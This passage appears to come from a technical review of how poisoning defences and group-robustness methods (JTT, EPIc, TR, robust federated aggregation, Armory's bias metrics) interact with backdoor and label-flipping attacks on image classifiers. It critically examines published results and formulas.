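The next table compares the ordinary version of each method with a version that could not amplify poison. For the subpopulation attack, success is the relative fall in accuracy on the attacked group. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

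| Method and data | Attack | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 0.3 → 97.7 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 83.6 → 82.6 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.5 → 20.4 | 81.4 → 78.0 | 91.0 → 86.7 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 0.8 → 31.4 | 82.3 → 61.6 | 90.8 → 66.0 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Single images | 13.3 → 20.0 | 75.9 → 76.1 | 91.3 → 89.9 |
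| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.4 → 15.8 | 79.3 → 77.3 | 93.1 → 79.4 |

The CelebA backdoor is the clearest case. Its success rate rose from near zero to 97.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Neither worst-group accuracy nor overall accuracy changed noticeably, so even an evaluator who checked every group on clean images would have missed the backdoor. The single-image result is much weaker, because the difference between 13.3% and 20% is one image in 15.

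The version that could not amplify poison is an unusually safe baseline. I roughly calculated from the group sizes that ordinary JTT raises the poison's share of the CelebA training examples from 1% to about 7.5%, while amplifying everything except the poison lowers it to below 0.2%. Ordinary training would fall between the two and might be more vulnerable than the 0.3% figure would lead one to expect.

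Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did compare JTT with ordinary training for a subpopulation attack on CelebA. The figures are percentages.

| Poison in training set | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 43.3 | 82.2 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 6.3 | 41.1 | 83.3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 14.1 | 45.0 | 77.9 |
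| 2% | 0.3 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

With little poison, JTT nearly doubled worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced accuracy on the attacked group. With 2% poison, almost all of the benefit disappeared. The false labels had little effect on ordinary training at any poison level, so the danger came from JTT, the method meant to protect small groups.

### A theorem about loss, and its limits

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a rule based on loss cannot amplify minorities without amplifying poison. The setting has two classes and one irrelevant feature with two values, which gives four groups. Let $p_g$ be the average probability a model gives to the true class in group $g$. If the attacker flips the labels of examples from that group, the model gives their false label an average probability of $1-p_g$.

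Suppose the attacker flips labels in the group with the highest value, $p_{\max}$. Lemma 4.1 concludes that the poison has a lower average label probability than any honest group:

$$1-p_{\max}<p_g\quad\text{for every group } g .$$

The lemma assumes that $p_{\max}$ is greater than $1-p_g$ for every group, on the grounds that poison is rare and the model should fit honest labels better. But rearranging that assumption gives the conclusion, so the lemma adds little to the assumption.

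Theorem 4.2 turns the statement about averages into one about individual examples. Let $G_c$ be the label probability of a random honest example and $G_p$ that of a random poisoned one, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$. The theorem assumes that the two are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, if

$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2},$$

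then the honest example has a lower loss than the poisoned one with probability greater than $1-\epsilon$.

The proof uses the midpoint between the two means. The loss is the negative logarithm of the label probability, so the honest example has the lower loss whenever $G_c$ lies above the midpoint and $G_p$ below it. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far to one side of its mean, gives each event a probability of at least

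$$\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2+d^2},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}.$$

Because the examples are independent, the probability that both events occur is at least the square of this fraction. The condition on $\sigma$ makes that square at least $1-\epsilon$.

The condition is strict, since 90% confidence requires $\sigma$ to be at most 0.116 times the difference between the means. JTT's first model misclassified about 95% of waterbirds on land, so the average probability it gave to their true class can't have been much above one half. The difference between the means can't be much above one half either, which limits $\sigma$ to about 0.06.

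The theorem is less of a problem for filters than for methods like JTT. If poison has a higher loss than clean minority examples, any loss threshold low enough to amplify the minority also amplifies the poison. But a filter that removed the highest-loss examples first would usually remove the poison before the minority, and could keep the minority by stopping in time. In the EPIc experiments, however, EPIc removed poison and minority examples at similar rates, so there was no good time to stop.

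### Combining a filter with amplification

The obvious remedy is to use EPIc to identify suspicious images and keep JTT from amplifying them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this against the Waterbirds backdoor, stopping EPIc at three points in training, measured in epochs (passes through the data). Stopping later marks more images as suspicious. Figures are percentages with standard deviations.

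| Images barred from amplification | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 78.0 ± 4.1 | 86.7 ± 1.2 |
| EPIc stopped at epoch 3 | 14.8 ± 4.0 | 76.5 ± 3.8 | 91.9 ± 0.3 |
| EPIc stopped at epoch 5 | 6.7 ± 1.7 | 73.4 ± 7.4 | 82.8 ± 7.3 |
| EPIc stopped at epoch 7 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 6.6 | 93.4 ± 0.2 |
| Exactly the poison | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |

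Stopping at epoch 7 nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered worst-group accuracy by 36 points. It also gave the highest overall accuracy in the table, so a developer who looked only at attack success and overall accuracy would choose the worst option for the smallest group. Stopping at epoch 5 cut attack success by two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues consider the combination unsuccessful, though a developer willing to accept some risk might find stopping at epoch 5 a useful compromise.

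*FR-Train* (2020) had earlier found a similar problem in tabular data about people. It flipped labels in COMPAS and UCI Adult, then cleaned the data before applying fair training methods. This combination did not always improve accuracy and fairness, and sometimes lowered them. The paper's own method, which pursues both goals in one training process, lost little accuracy or fairness, so the conflict may be easier to avoid when the poisoning defence and fair training are designed together.

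A defence could also compare the training data with a small set of images known to be clean. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect this to harm minorities too if the clean set has the same group proportions as the training data, because it would contain few minority examples. A set of 100 CelebA images would include about one blond man on average. A clean set balanced between groups might solve the problem, but someone would have to collect and label it.

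STRIP screens images after training by disturbing each incoming image and flagging it if the model's predictions remain unusually certain. It also failed on a model trained with JTT, where no threshold separated triggered images from clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that JTT's strong restrictions on the model make all its predictions uncertain.

### Robust averaging in federated learning

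A federated server cannot remove individual images, so its defences restrict the participants' updates. The coordinate median takes the middle value for each model parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the extreme values before averaging. SparseFed keeps only the largest changes, which here affect less than 5% of the parameters. An update that helps a small group may be unusual enough for any of these rules to suppress it.

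Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 participants, ten per round, and compared each rule with plain averaging. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Defence | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate median | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
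| SparseFed, with momentum | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, with momentum, minorities held by few participants | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median's damage was the hardest to detect from overall accuracy, which rose slightly while worst-group accuracy fell by almost 24 points, more than five standard errors. The other defences lowered overall accuracy enough to arouse suspicion, at least on average.

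In the last row, only 10% of participants held any minority images. The fall was 12 points larger than when all participants held some, but the standard error of that difference is about 19 points. Jebreel and colleagues tested the median against label flipping and also found that it could leave the source class poorly recognised.

### A backdoor defence with results for each class

Papers on backdoor defences rarely report accuracy for each class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Trapping and Removing (TR), is an exception. TR keeps all the training images and adds a small branch alongside the main network, on the theory that a simple branch learns a trigger faster than a deep network. Extra terms in the training loss push the small branch and the main network to learn different features and make different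 predictions. After training, the developer deletes the small branch, which removes most of the backdoor.

Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, TR reduced attack success to about 1% or less, and average clean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% for the undefended models. Zhu and colleagues also compare the recall of each class in a clean model with that in a model trained on poisoned data with TR:

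| CIFAR-10 class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 90.8 | 96.0 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 92.4 | 86.9 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Poisoned data with TR | 84.4 | 95.7 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 92.7 | 85.5 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Class 0, the target class, lost 6.4 points of accuracy, more than four standard errors, although Zhu and colleagues call the decreases minor. Class 0 accounts for 0.64 points of the 1.1-point fall in overall accuracy. The next largest loss was 2.8 points in class 3, while class 8 gained 2.0.

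False labels would normally raise the target class's recall, but TR's design may explain why it fell. Zhu and colleagues observed that the small branch soon assigns every image to the target class, including those that truly belong there. TR rewards the main network for disagreeing with the small branch, so it also discourages correct predictions of the target class. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but argue that the main network still learns nearly all the images that belong to the target class, because it dominates the combined prediction for them.

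The table does not name the attack. It also has no row for the same poisoned data without TR, so readers cannot separate the effect of the defence from that of the poison. Chance variation in training may also explain the difference between the two rows, though 6.4 points would be unusually large.

GTSRB, the German traffic sign collection, tests whether TR neglects rare classes. Zhu and colleagues report recall for nine classes that each make up less than 0.8% of the training data. Recall was 100% in both models for classes 0, 32 and 42. The table shows the other six:

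| GTSRB class | Clean model | Poisoned data with TR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 86.67 | 96.67 | +10.00 |
| 24 | 98.89 | 100.00 | +1.11 |
| 27 | 76.67 | 69.67 | −7.00 |
| 29 | 96.67 | 97.78 | +1.11 |
| 37 | 43.33 | 38.33 | −5.00 |
| 41 | 98.33 | 93.33 | −5.00 |

The largest losses were 7 points in class 27 and 5 points each in classes 37 and 41, while class 19 gained 10. Most of the percentages for these four classes are consistent with 60 test images per class, so a 5-point loss is three images and a 10-point gain is six. The 69.67% is probably a misprint, because no whole number of images out of 60 gives it and it does not match the average that Zhu and colleagues report for the nine classes. These results show no sign of general harm to rare classes, but a 10-point loss in any one rare class could easily go undetected.

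The GTSRB table omits class 1, which is the target class in those experiments and the one the CIFAR-10 results suggest checking first. The table does show how much an average can hide even without an attack. Zhu and colleagues report 99.3% overall accuracy for clean training on GTSRB, but the clean model recognised only 43% of the signs in class 37.

### Measuring whether a defence treats subclasses unequally

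An evaluator can look for unequal treatment even without group labels. The *Poisoning* page for Armory, a program for testing attacks and defences, describes two measures for this. A separate, pretrained network first produces an internal representation of every image. Armory then splits each class into two subclasses, typical images and outliers, according to how well each image fits with its neighbours.

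Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the two subclasses of class $C$. If $f$ counts the images that a filter removes and $m$ counts those that the model classifies correctly, the measures are

$$\text{filter bias}=\frac{f(C_1)}{|C_1|}-\frac{f(C_2)}{|C_2|},\qquad
\text{model bias}=\frac{m(C_1)}{|C_1|}-\frac{m(C_2)}{|C_2|}.$$

Both range from −1 to 1, and zero means equal treatment. If a filter removes 45 of 900 typical dogs and 30 of 100 unusual ones, its filter bias is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. The count should include only unpoisoned images, because a perfect filter would otherwise look biased if most of the poison were among the unusual dogs.

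Armory also reports a p-value from a chi-squared test for each class and treats a higher value as a sign of less bias. This can mislead because the p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the bias. Removal rates of 5% and 6% give a p-value of about 0.7 with 900 typical images and 100 outliers, but below 0.0001 with 100 times as many of each.

A third measure, filter perplexity, compares the share $p_i$ of wrongly removed images that belong to class $i$ with the share $q_i$ of all clean images that belong to that class, across all classes. Armory's documentation defines perplexity as $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$ and gives its range as 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. But KL divergence is never negative, so this formula never gives less than 1. A minus sign in the exponent would fix this. With that change and ten equal classes, a filter that takes half of its wrongly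 removed images from one class and the rest evenly from the others would score 0.6.

Perplexity can't replace filter bias, because a filter that discards equal numbers of unusual members from every class would get a perfect perplexity of 1 if the classes are the same size. Model bias alone doesn't show that a defence caused harm, since models trained on clean data are often less accurate on unusual images too. An evaluator also needs the model bias of a clean control model and of the poisoned model without the defence.

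In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) applied a measure of discrimination between subpopulations to several defences. They found that many improved robustness to poisoning but reduced fairness, and recommended making the measure a standard part of testing defences. Armory also reports clean accuracy for the source class and the percentage of images filtered out of each class, so developers can use it to check for some of this damage without choosing subgroups.
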